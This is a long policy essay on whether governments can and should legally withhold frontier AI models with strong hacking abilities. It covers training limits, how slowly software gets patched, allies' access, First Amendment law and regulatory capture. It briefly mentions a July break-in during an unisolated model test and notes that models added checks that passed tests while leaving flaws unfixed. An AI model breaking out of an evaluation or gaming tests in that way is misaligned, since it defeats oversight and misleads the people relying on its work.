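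Barnett argues that it is much easier to stop a model from being trained than to control it afterward. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 AI chips, which are hard to hide. A cluster of a few chips can run the finished model, and its weights take up about a terabyte and are easy to copy. Even if a government deleted a dangerous model, it might have no way to prove to a rival that every copy was gone.

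The paper proposes keeping open the option of an international limit on training. States would move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips, restrict research that makes training cheaper, and let other states verify all this. Monitoring is feasible today because most of the chips are in relatively few large data centres and a handful of factories make nearly all the best ones, but both facts could change.

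Better training methods are the most persistent threat to the plan. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low end, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train now would take about 120 in four years. At the high end, it would take three in two years. The paper rates this progress as almost impossible to reverse, like the development or release of a dangerous model, but classes states' refusal of inspections as reversible.

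Barnett recommends acting early because nobody can tell in advance when the last chance to contain a dangerous capability will pass. This argument is persuasive for dangers that cannot be remedied afterwards, but weaker for hacking, where each repaired flaw makes a published model a little less useful to attackers. If Mythos-level hacking was the capability governments needed to contain, they had lost their chance by November 2026. They may still have a chance to contain a model that could help start a pandemic or automate AI research.

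The two papers disagree less than they appear to. Both imply that withholding does most good while no substitute exists. In Commey's terms, Barnett wants governments to lower λ_S, and Commey accepts that national policy affects it. They disagree about whether governments can keep substitutes from appearing without imposing too great a burden. Barnett's plan would require governments to restrict research and inspect one another's data centres for years.

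### What could close the gaps?

Covering internal use is the most practical remedy. Europe's Code of Practice already extends to it, and some of the American bills would too. But a rule that only required testing before internal use would not have prevented the July break-in, which happened during a test. Lawmakers would need to require developers to isolate dangerous tests, watch them as they run and be able to stop them.

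The law could also require an outside inquiry after a serious failure. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks investigators need the models involved, full transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to search training data for similar incidents. METR's access to OpenAI depended on an invitation, and its researchers admitted that, while negotiating the text, they were conscious that they might discourage other companies from inviting anyone. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about that.

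Protecting weights from theft matters most for the very best models, whose capabilities nobody else has, and helps little when a capability is about to become public. Commey gives each route to a substitute its own rate, and these rates can be added together. Suppose attackers find a substitute at a rate of 0.2 a year through theft and 0.2 through their own research. Ending theft would double their average wait from two and a half years to five. If a foreign open-weight model added another 1.6 a year, ending theft would lengthen the wait only from 6 months to about 6.7.

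Limits on chips could slow the developers who would produce those substitutes, but Commey observes that the limits cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing a model it has already trained. American policy on chip exports has also not consistently moved in one direction. In January 2026 the government began considering exports of chips at the level of Nvidia's H200 to approved users in China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them.

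Cloud companies could check who rents enough chips to run a large model and watch for signs of attacks. This would inconvenience criminals who cannot buy 64 chips of their own. Price would not stop them, since AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised rates, against about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. But they could turn to a cloud company in a country without such checks, or to a smaller model that needs less hardware. The checks would barely affect states with their own data centres.

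Only an agreement that includes China would reach the developers who now publish the strongest weights. Barnett's version would be very hard to negotiate because states would have to prove they had no large stores of hidden chips, possibly including at military sites. A narrower promise not to publish the weights of models above an agreed level of hacking skill would be easier to check, because publication is visible to everyone and the British and American testers had assessed Kimi K3 within a week of its launch, before its weights were public. Such a promise would not cover secret military models, and China would give up some of the influence its open models bring. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which suggests that at least one Chinese developer sees a reason for limits, even though the model still matched Mythos 5.

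## Who pays when a capability is withheld by law?

A law that withholds a model with strong hacking skills delays the people who fix software as well as those who attack it. If attackers have other tools and defenders do not, the law favors the attackers. How much defenders lose depends on which step was slowing them down. After someone finds a flaw, someone has to confirm that it is real and write a fix, and the owners of affected machines have to install it.

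### What slows repairs

Anthropic's Project Glasswing provides the best public record of these later steps. Anthropic gives chosen defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, and it also reports flaws in open-source software to the maintainers and keeps a public ledger of these reports. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes a review of the ledger by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. By 2 November the project had produced 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had listed 7,349. Garrity counted 5,276 after removing duplicates and withdrawn reports. Anthropic had marked 217 of these as fixed, had reported another 4,866 to maintainers, and had yet to report 193.

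The figure of 217 is probably too low. Anthropic (2026) says maintainers have repaired 629 of the 5,087 flaws it disclosed, or about one in eight. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the 629 includes repairs by maintainers who never answered Anthropic's report. The two counts also show different trends. VulnCheck (2026), in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, complains that Anthropic marked only 15 more flaws as fixed in two months, while adding nearly 12,000 findings. But Anthropic's broader count rose by 208 over roughly the same period, from the 421 that Garrity (2026) gave for September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the model, so neither is neutral. On either count, most of the reported flaws are still open.

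Confirming the findings is one bottleneck. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. Anthropic has also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them, and these maintainers, often volunteers, must do the checking. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, had published 34 of Anthropic's reports by early November. He had rejected 19, confirmed six as minor and still had nine to assess. Maintainers also cannot rely on Claude's severity ratings to decide what to read first. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 percent critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent.

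AI helps less with repairing software flaws than with finding them. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on repairing six serious, complicated flaws. A repair counted as a success only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the flaw without wrongly changing the program's behaviour. Both models had low success rates. They often repaired only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that passed the tests but left the underlying fault in place. The researchers chose hard cases and sometimes gave the models incorrect information, so results on routine flaws might be better.

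Organisations are also slow to install patches. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers had already exploited and 107 days for others, based on data from February 2026. Organisations may have sped up since. By contrast, attackers exploited high-severity flaws within three days on average in the third quarter of 2026, according to findings by the security firm Rapid7 reported in *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026).

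These delays limit what defenders can do with a head start of four to seven months, the lag that the AI Security Institute measured for open-weight models. If owners install repairs at a constant rate, with the median delay of 107 days, a four-month head start would leave 45 percent of the flaws open, and a seven-month one would leave 25 percent. If defenders spent the first two months finding and checking the flaws and writing the repairs, those figures would be 67 and 37 percent.

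Some defenders fix flaws much faster. Anthropic says that one release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company and Glasswing partner, contained over five times as many patches as usual. Cornelißen points out that the ledger omits repairs partners make to their own products. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand flaws in October. Organisations like these would lose a great deal under a total ban, but vetted access would prevent most of that loss. An understaffed project would lose less, because it already has more reports than it can handle.

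### What attackers used instead

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) says the attackers combined hacking software designed for authorised security testing with cheap open models, or with illegally resold access to hosted ones. This made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the weaknesses they exploited were not new. The agency thought ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

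A ban on releasing stronger models would not have stopped these attacks, since the attackers already had what they needed. The victims did not need a frontier model to protect themselves, so withholding one would have done them little harm. But the NCSC can report only attacks that somebody noticed, and it describes these tools as noisy and easy to detect. A ban is mainly meant to delay quieter attackers who use unknown flaws, and they might not appear in the NCSC's evidence.

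The number of findings marked as duplicates in the Glasswing ledger rose from 2 in September to 1,670 in November, which hints that flaws do not stay secret for long. VulnCheck argues that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to discover the flaw. If that explains the increase, attackers with other tools could be finding some of the same flaws.

### Allies who lose access

When the US government's June order led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, users in allied countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that customers who reached the models through big cloud platforms lost access at the same time, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic. Some businesses had built the models into their daily operations and had to stop mid-task, with no contractual remedy.

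Few countries could replace such a model themselves. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier AI. Isambard-AI, the main supercomputer in Britain's public AI capacity, draws about 5 megawatts, and a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski worry that an ally could lose the best defensive models while its attackers used open-weight models or ordinary commercial accounts. They accept that this is mostly a future danger, since most break-ins still exploit basic security failings and much defensive work, such as sorting logs or reviewing code, does not need a frontier model.

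They want governments that restrict models to publish their criteria, consult allies in advance, exempt some allied users and provide remedies. The exemptions would let allied cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders keep a model that the public lost. They also advise countries without frontier developers to use at least two suppliers and to store an open-weight model on their own machines as a fallback. They estimate that the computing needed to run such models for government and critical infrastructure would cost tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Foreign taxpayers would therefore pay part of the cost of an American restriction.

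Allies probably would not trust a broad guarantee. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves point to satellite navigation, where Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, because Washington could deny access to GPS in a crisis. A law on AI would almost certainly keep an emergency exception too. A narrower promise to named defenders is more believable, because the restricting government gives up less by letting them keep a model. It would still carry some risk, since every additional organisation with access is another place from which an attacker could steal the model.

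Critics may also say that an interruption of less than three weeks proves little, and Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that they are generalising from one case. They reply that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown it works. The timing of a restriction also matters. If a law held a model back before launch, foreign customers would wait longer for it, but they would not have built a business on a model that was then suddenly withdrawn.

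### Small developers, open weights and researchers

Compliance costs are a bigger burden for small companies because much of the work is the same regardless of size. Suppose testing, audits and legal advice cost $5 million a year. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion, and 10 percent for one that takes in $50 million. A start-up with one product would also find it harder to survive a long wait for approval.

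A size threshold like California's exempts small companies, even one with a dangerous model, and it penalizes companies for growing past the threshold. If the duties cost $5 million and began at $50 million in revenue, a company that grew from $49 million to $51 million would owe more than the $2 million it gained. It would be better to apply the duty to withhold to every developer whose model passes the capability trigger, and to vary the paperwork and fees by size. The government could pay to test small developers' models, which would probably be cheap because few small developers would reach a high trigger.

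A threshold that exempts small firms does not in itself entrench large ones. Internal use of withheld models poses a greater risk. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. If a law kept such a model off the market but let its developer keep using it, the developer would have a better programming tool than any competitor could buy. Limits on internal use, like those in the SAFE AI draft, would reduce that advantage.

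Open-weight developers could comply with such a law only by removing the dangerous skill in training or not releasing the weights. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an industry letter written in July 2026, after reports that the US might restrict Chinese open-weight models. In it, the Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and member companies, asked for safeguards based on a model's capability, users and deployment rather than on whether its weights were public. The association cited a survey of founders backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator, in which nearly half of responding companies ran most of their production work on open-weight models.

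Two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Hugging Face and others argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite in Washington that week. Each side had money at stake, because open models increase demand for Nvidia's chips and take customers from closed ones.

The survey shows how many businesses depend on open models. A ban that applies only above a high threshold would let them keep the models they already run, but they would not get the next improvement. The Little Tech letter also says that most users will reach the largest open models through cloud companies, which can keep logs and limit use, except when an attacker has enough hardware to run the model without them.

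Independent researchers need permission from the companies they study. Mierczuk and colleagues at the password company 1Password tested the two models under OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for verified security users, and their results were unflattering to both. A university group without a corporate security team might find it harder to qualify. If the law made restrictions more common, it should also reserve some access for research and forbid companies from refusing applicants because their findings might be embarrassing.

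### How a law could share out access

A company that chooses its own partners can act quickly and knows its model well. But it may favour its customers, and it doesn't have to explain its choices to anyone. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* describes the three access tiers that Anthropic introduced in October. These are easier to apply for than a closed partnership, but the company still sets them.

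A statute could set out the criteria publicly. Applicants might have to show that they maintain or defend the software they want to examine, can keep the model secure, and can act on what it finds. The Glasswing record is a good argument for that last condition, since an organisation that cannot check or repair flaws would only lengthen the queue. But applying the condition strictly would exclude volunteers and poorly funded hospitals, which may need the most help.

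Such organisations could receive the results without access to the model. Anthropic's OSS Scanner already does roughly this for open-source projects, which can request a scan and get the findings free. A public agency could run a similar service and pay specialists to check the findings first, so that a maintainer like Stenberg would have fewer false reports to sort through.

Priority access to the model for critical infrastructure should extend to its suppliers. A hospital usually cannot fix the software it buys, so the company or volunteer that maintains the software needs the model first. The hospital needs prompt warning and staff to install the fix.

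Refused applicants should get written reasons and an appeal to someone independent of the developer. The appeal should be quick because the head start is short. A three-month appeal would use up 43 percent of a seven-month head start and 75 percent of a four-month one. The agency could offer a scan while the appeal is pending.

The law would also have to provide for audits of approved users, since the NCSC found attackers using resold access. Auditors could compare a sample of each user's requests with the software that user had permission to test, and suspend accounts whose requests did not match. The request logs would be dangerous because they would describe unrepaired flaws. Inspecting them where they are already stored would be safer than copying them to one government database.

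### What compulsion adds

Many of these burdens would arise even if the developer withheld the model voluntarily. Anthropic chose to keep Mythos-class skills from the public for nine weeks, and defenders outside its programme waited just as they would have under a law. Researchers would also lack the model, and an open-weight developer that chose to hold back its weights would disappoint the same users as one that the law required to do so.

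A legal requirement to withhold a capability adds the cost of proving compliance, and it binds developers that had good reasons to judge the risk differently. A mistaken rule can hold up every company at once, whereas customers can go elsewhere if a single company makes a mistake. But a law that binds every developer also removes the competitive disadvantage of caution, and it can give users who are refused access a right of appeal that companies otherwise don't have to offer.

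A legal restriction may also outlast its usefulness. A company can lift its own restriction in a day, but officials may hesitate because they are likely to get more blame for an attack that follows a release than for repairs that the restriction prevented. For hacking skills, the law could make each restriction lapse after six months, about the lag Barry estimated for open-weight models, unless the authority showed that attackers still had nothing comparable. Otherwise, defenders without approval could still be waiting for a model after attackers had downloaded an equivalent one.

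## Can a government lawfully hold this power, and can it be trusted with it?

Congress could probably give an agency the power to block a dangerous model if the law set clear standards and let the developer go to court quickly. The developer's best argument against such a law would be that it violates the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech".

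American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are bans on speech before anyone has made it. In 1971 the government tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court refused. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, take a demanding test from that case. To block publication, the government must show that it is sure to cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". They cite one judge who thought the government had met this test, and who in 1979 barred a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter on the same subject, because the order no longer served a purpose. A restriction on one company's AI model would also lose its purpose once someone else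 released a similar model.

A licensing rule is also a prior restraint, because the speaker needs permission first, but courts will accept one with enough safeguards. Mark and Scher list four: clear standards for granting or refusing a licence, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. The last is a problem for safety cases, which require the developer to prove that its model is safe. If a court treated the model as speech, the government might have to prove that it is dangerous instead. A law that delayed a model's release until the agency finished its tests, however long they took, would also be vulnerable to challenge, because it would not guarantee a prompt decision.

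### When software counts as speech

Whether a model counts as speech is unsettled. The dispute goes back to Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley who wrote an encryption program. Export rules then covered encryption along with weapons, and the State Department refused to let him share the program or a paper describing it. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to express ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. It left open whether this was also true of object code, the version a machine runs.

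Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, points out that the Bernstein decision has no legal force. The court withdrew it so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government settled before the rehearing.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code in general, because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. But the court told the lower court to apply a fairly lenient test to the export rules, and did not decide whether they passed. A year later, a third appeals court applied the same test to a law against distributing a program for unlocking DVDs, and upheld the law.

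These rulings are narrower than the slogan "code is speech", which many people in the software industry use to sum them up. In February 2026 a fourth appeals court, the Third Circuit, rejected the slogan. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a working pistol, and New Jersey had made it a crime to send such files to residents without a manufacturer's licence. The court's opinion, reproduced in Defense Distributed's *Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time* (2026), holds that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code. To get protection, a company must show what its code communicates, to whom, and how those people use it. The judges use the legal scholar Orin Kerr's example that nobody has a free-speech right to rob a bank, even though doing so is an instructive way to teach bank robbery. They add that laws against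 distributing ransomware are not automatically unconstitutional.

Defense Distributed lost because its complaint never explained what its files for printing guns expressed, so the court did not decide whether such files are speech. The company has asked the Supreme Court whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more", and argues that the appeals courts now disagree (Defense Distributed, 2026). New Jersey declined to respond until the Court asked it to, according to the Supreme Court's docket (*No. 26-184*, 2026). Such a request usually means that at least one justice is interested, but the Court turns down most of these petitions.

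### Weights, access and answers

A court would probably not treat publishing weights, selling access to a model and answering a user's request alike.

Weights have the weakest claim to protection. Rozenshtein argues that they are machine instructions made up of billions of numbers that even experts cannot read, and that people share them so others can run the model, not to communicate with each other. He allows for rare exceptions, such as publishing weights to protest AI regulation.

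Paradis (2024), a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, argues the opposite in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. Paradis sees a language model as a compilation of speech because its developers decide which text it learns from and how much each part counts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is itself expressive. Paradis adds that it does not matter whether people can read the numbers that make up a model, since nobody can read the marks on a CD either.

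That reply defeats half of Rozenshtein's argument. The other half still holds, because a CD plays the song that the musician recorded, but a model that can build exploits will build ones its developer never chose or saw. Paradis's theory works best against a law that penalises a model for its point of view, whereas a ban on models that can break into computers would regulate what they do. The Third Circuit's decision, issued after both articles, makes that distinction more important.

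Selling access to a hosted model is more like supplying a tool that people use to speak. Rozenshtein accepts that users may have a right to run a model, just as the government could not ban a video game merely because its object code is not speech. Salib (2024) argues that a model's answers are nobody's protected speech, because neither the developer nor the user has thought or endorsed them. But he says the First Amendment still applies to rules on tools for speaking, though less strictly. A law that took a general chatbot off the market would therefore be harder to defend than one that required its weights to stay private, since most users never need the weights. A law that required developers to block only certain requests, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, would be easier to defend than either.

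An AI's answer has the best claim to First Amendment protection, at least when it consists of words for a person to read. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat it as the user's own speech, amplified by a tool, and note that the First Amendment protects listeners as well as speakers. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, also thinks many chatbot answers are protected. The first court to face the question said early in the case that it was "not prepared" to decide it, and the parties later settled. FIRE, a free-speech group, argues that if answers had no protection, officials could dictate them.

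A law that required developers to withhold only working exploits would probably be easier to defend in court than one that also covered explanations of software flaws. A working exploit is code written to do something to a machine, while an explanation of a flaw is closer to an article in a technical journal. Paradis notes that courts have also given governments more room to punish people who distribute instructions for crimes such as making illegal drugs.

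### Which test would a court apply?

If a court found that a law restricted speech based on its content, the law would face strict scrutiny. It would have to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, and most laws fail that test. A restriction that didn't depend on content would face intermediate scrutiny and need only a substantial connection to an important government interest. Mark and Scher expect a licensing law to contain both content-based and content-neutral rules, with content mattering in tests for bioweapon instructions because the tester has to read what the model writes.

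A law triggered by a model's ability to break into computers would probably face intermediate scrutiny and survive it. Courts have accepted highway safety and energy conservation as important interests, and protecting hospitals from attack is at least as important. Strict scrutiny would seriously threaten the law, though it might still survive. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government stop a group from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to two designated terrorist organisations, without requiring proof that either was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher work for organisations that worry about AI catastrophes, so they have some reason to be optimistic about regulation. But Paradis, who wants strict scrutiny, also says that national security laws can survive it.

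Narrow tailoring also means that a law must not leave much of the problem it targets unaddressed. A company could argue that blocking its model achieves little while a rival offers the same capability. Anthropic made this argument about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in June, and any American developer could now make it about Chinese open-weight models.

A law that only required disclosure would not avoid the First Amendment either. The Institute for Law & AI reports that in March 2026 a judge refused to suspend AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to describe their training data. But he warned that xAI, which had sued, had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits".

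### Stretching older statutes

The government could also lose because Congress never gave it the power. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides something of great economic or political importance. War on the Rocks notes that the doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February 2026 decision to strike down tariffs the administration had imposed under emergency powers. Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued over the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, relies on the same doctrine.

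*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that export law fits some parts of an AI service better than others. Weights fit best, because they are the technology itself. But a hosted model's weights stay on the company's servers, so a control on them would mainly affect the company's foreign staff. Individual answers might count as technology if they contained information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. But Just Security asks who the exporter would be when a model produces that information at a user's request.

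Access to a hosted model is the hardest part for export law to cover. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if the company "releases" it. In 2016 the Commerce Department said that potential access was not a release, and a user of Fable 5 sees the model's answers but not its weights. The department could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's skill by collecting enough of its answers. But its own rules do not treat giving a foreigner object code in the United States as an export, even though an engineer can, with effort, work backwards from it to the source code.

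The president's emergency powers over foreign transactions cover more kinds of dealing, including some cloud services. But the Berman Amendment prevents their use against "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

Congress could fix nearly all of this with a new statute, because it can define an export or a covered model as it likes, but it could not fix a First Amendment problem in the same way. Mark and Scher agree that Congress must act but worry that an agency's ordinary rule-making afterward would be too slow for AI.

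### Punishing a disfavoured company

The government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 gives critics a good example of how even a lawful power could be misused. In February the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk". According to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful AI Models?*, a federal judge found that this was probably unlawful retaliation for speech. After the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated, writing that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber skills.

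David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave a different account. He said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. If his account is right, the order was a defensible last resort. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) urged the department to say publicly what the threat was, what would remove it and whether other models shared it.

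Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had asked for a blocking power, but with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". A judge could provide much of that protection. The law could let an official block a hosted model at once, but the block would lapse unless the official persuaded a federal judge within, say, 14 days. In the earlier comparison of the bills, the order under Anthropic's draft came on day 79, after attacks had begun on day 60. An official with this emergency power could have acted on day 58, when the evaluator's report arrived. The agency should also have to show the judge that it had run the same tests on comparable models, which would make it harder to single out one company.

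Customers should also be able to sue, since a developer may prefer to negotiate, as Anthropic did. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom thezvi quotes in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, asks who outside the AI labs has standing, the legal right to bring such a case. Congress could settle that by giving any business that loses access an explicit right to sue.

An independent agency would probably help less than a court. Congress can give an agency's head a fixed term, but in 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of several independent agencies while they challenged their dismissals. All three current bills would instead put the regulator in the Commerce Department. The president can dismiss the commerce secretary, who signed the June letter.

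These protections address only part of the objection. Judges tend to defer to the executive on national security, and two weeks offline can hurt a company even if it wins. A president who wanted to punish a developer could also do so through government contracts, which a law on model releases would not cover.

### Secret tests and a shortage of experts

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that only the companies know what officials are testing under the White House's unpublished framework. In the institute's news release *Cato's Londoño* (2026), he also asks whether a company that made a false safety claim would still be liable for the resulting damage if it had received the government's approval.

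Congress can answer both points. It can require the agency to publish its thresholds and reasons while keeping the test questions secret. Lawyers with security clearances could examine the secret evidence on the developer's behalf. The law could also provide that approval never protects a company that misled the agency.

Some secrecy would remain, so the public would have to take some of the agency's decisions on trust. Secrecy could also distort those decisions. Mark and Scher describe how officials often avoid prosecuting leaks because a trial might reveal more secrets. An agency could similarly allow the release of a dangerous model to avoid explaining in court how it had got past the model's safeguards.

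The shortage of experts is easier to fix, because money would solve much of it. A hundred specialists at $500,000 a year would cost $50 million annually, a quarter of one percent of the revenue of a company that takes in $20 billion a year. Congress could raise this through a levy on large developers and exempt the agency from ordinary government pay scales. If the law set the levy, companies could not threaten to cut it after a decision they disliked.

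Deadlines would limit the harm if the agency was still too slow. If the agency missed a deadline, the law could require it to ask a judge for a short extension and explain the delay, so that neither side won by default.

Higher pay would not stop staff from leaving for the companies they regulate. A one-year ban on working for any developer whose model they had assessed would reduce, but not eliminate, the temptation to please a future employer. It would also put off some good recruits.

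### Who writes the rules?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks called Amodei's November proposals regulatory capture, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). OpenAI invites the same suspicion because its blueprint offered a complete federal approach when Washington was looking for one. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the blueprint appeared the day after the June executive order, in the week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders.

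Sacks has warned that rules Anthropic favours would burden smaller firms, while Hashim found the bill Anthropic drafted in October too weak, partly because evaluators could certify themselves. Either problem could be a form of regulatory capture, since a company gains by raising its rivals' costs or by lowering its own.

We can learn little from a company's support for a rule, so it is better to ask whom the rule would burden. The October draft does badly on that test because it would have spared Anthropic stricter state laws in return for fairly light duties. The November proposals do better because their waiting period before a much stronger model helps build the next one would fall first on whichever company was ahead, and that has often been Anthropic. Sacks's charge is most convincing about audits and paperwork, which burden small firms most.

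Congress could reduce the danger by requiring the agency to publish the drafts that companies send it and to assign evaluators itself, so that developers could not choose lenient ones. But however Congress designed the system, the agency would still depend on the leading developers for much of what it knew about their models.

Cato's alternative is to rely more on the industry. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) calls the September accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves questions open. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londoño (2026) adds that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits, which endangers protected expression. The case for relying on the industry is sensible, since companies know their own models best and one company's mistake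 does not bind the others.

Wheeler (2026) replies in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope of their own oversight. The chemical industry's experience with Responsible Care supports his point. Relying on self-regulation has not kept the government from intervening, either. The Center for American Progress describes the administration's actions in 2026 as a "de facto licensing regime", which officials built without a statute. Londoño is right that this power needs limits, but that is a good reason to pass a law that sets them.

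Lawfare describes a compromise from the financial industry, where an industry body called FINRA writes binding rules for its members and the government can approve or change them. Every major frontier developer except xAI already belongs to a similar group, the Frontier Model Forum, but membership is voluntary and the group has no legal powers. A body like FINRA for AI could recruit experts more easily than a new agency could. Its largest members could also dominate it more easily, so the power to block a release should stay with the government and the courts.

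### The official and the executive

An official who blocks a safe model and an executive who releases a dangerous one can both do great harm, but they are held accountable in different ways.

| | Official who blocks a release | Executive who permits one |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | A court can demand them | Mostly what the company chooses to publish |
| Who can reverse the decision | A judge, the president or Congress | The board, or a regulator with power to withdraw the model |
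| Compensation for a mistake | Rarely available | Victims can sue, if they can trace the harm to the model |
| Visible result of a mistake | Few signs, such as flaws that stay open | An attack with identifiable victims |
| Personal incentive | Avoid blame for an attack | Increase revenue and the value of the company's shares |

American law generally bars claims for damages over officials' policy judgements, so a business that lost a model through an official's mistake would probably have to bear the loss. Executives face more lawsuits than officials do. The Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI* cites a tracker with nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. It gives the examples of a man who blames a chatbot's medical advice for his illness and a father who blames a chatbot for his son's suicide. Victims in such cases usually know which product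 was involved, unlike the victims of many cyberattacks.

The official is therefore likely to be too cautious and the executive too bold. Making blocks expire would correct the official's bias, and holding developers liable even after approval would correct some of the executive's. The official's mistakes are also easier to undo, since a judge can lift a wrongful block on a hosted model within days, while nobody can recall dangerous weights once an executive has published them.
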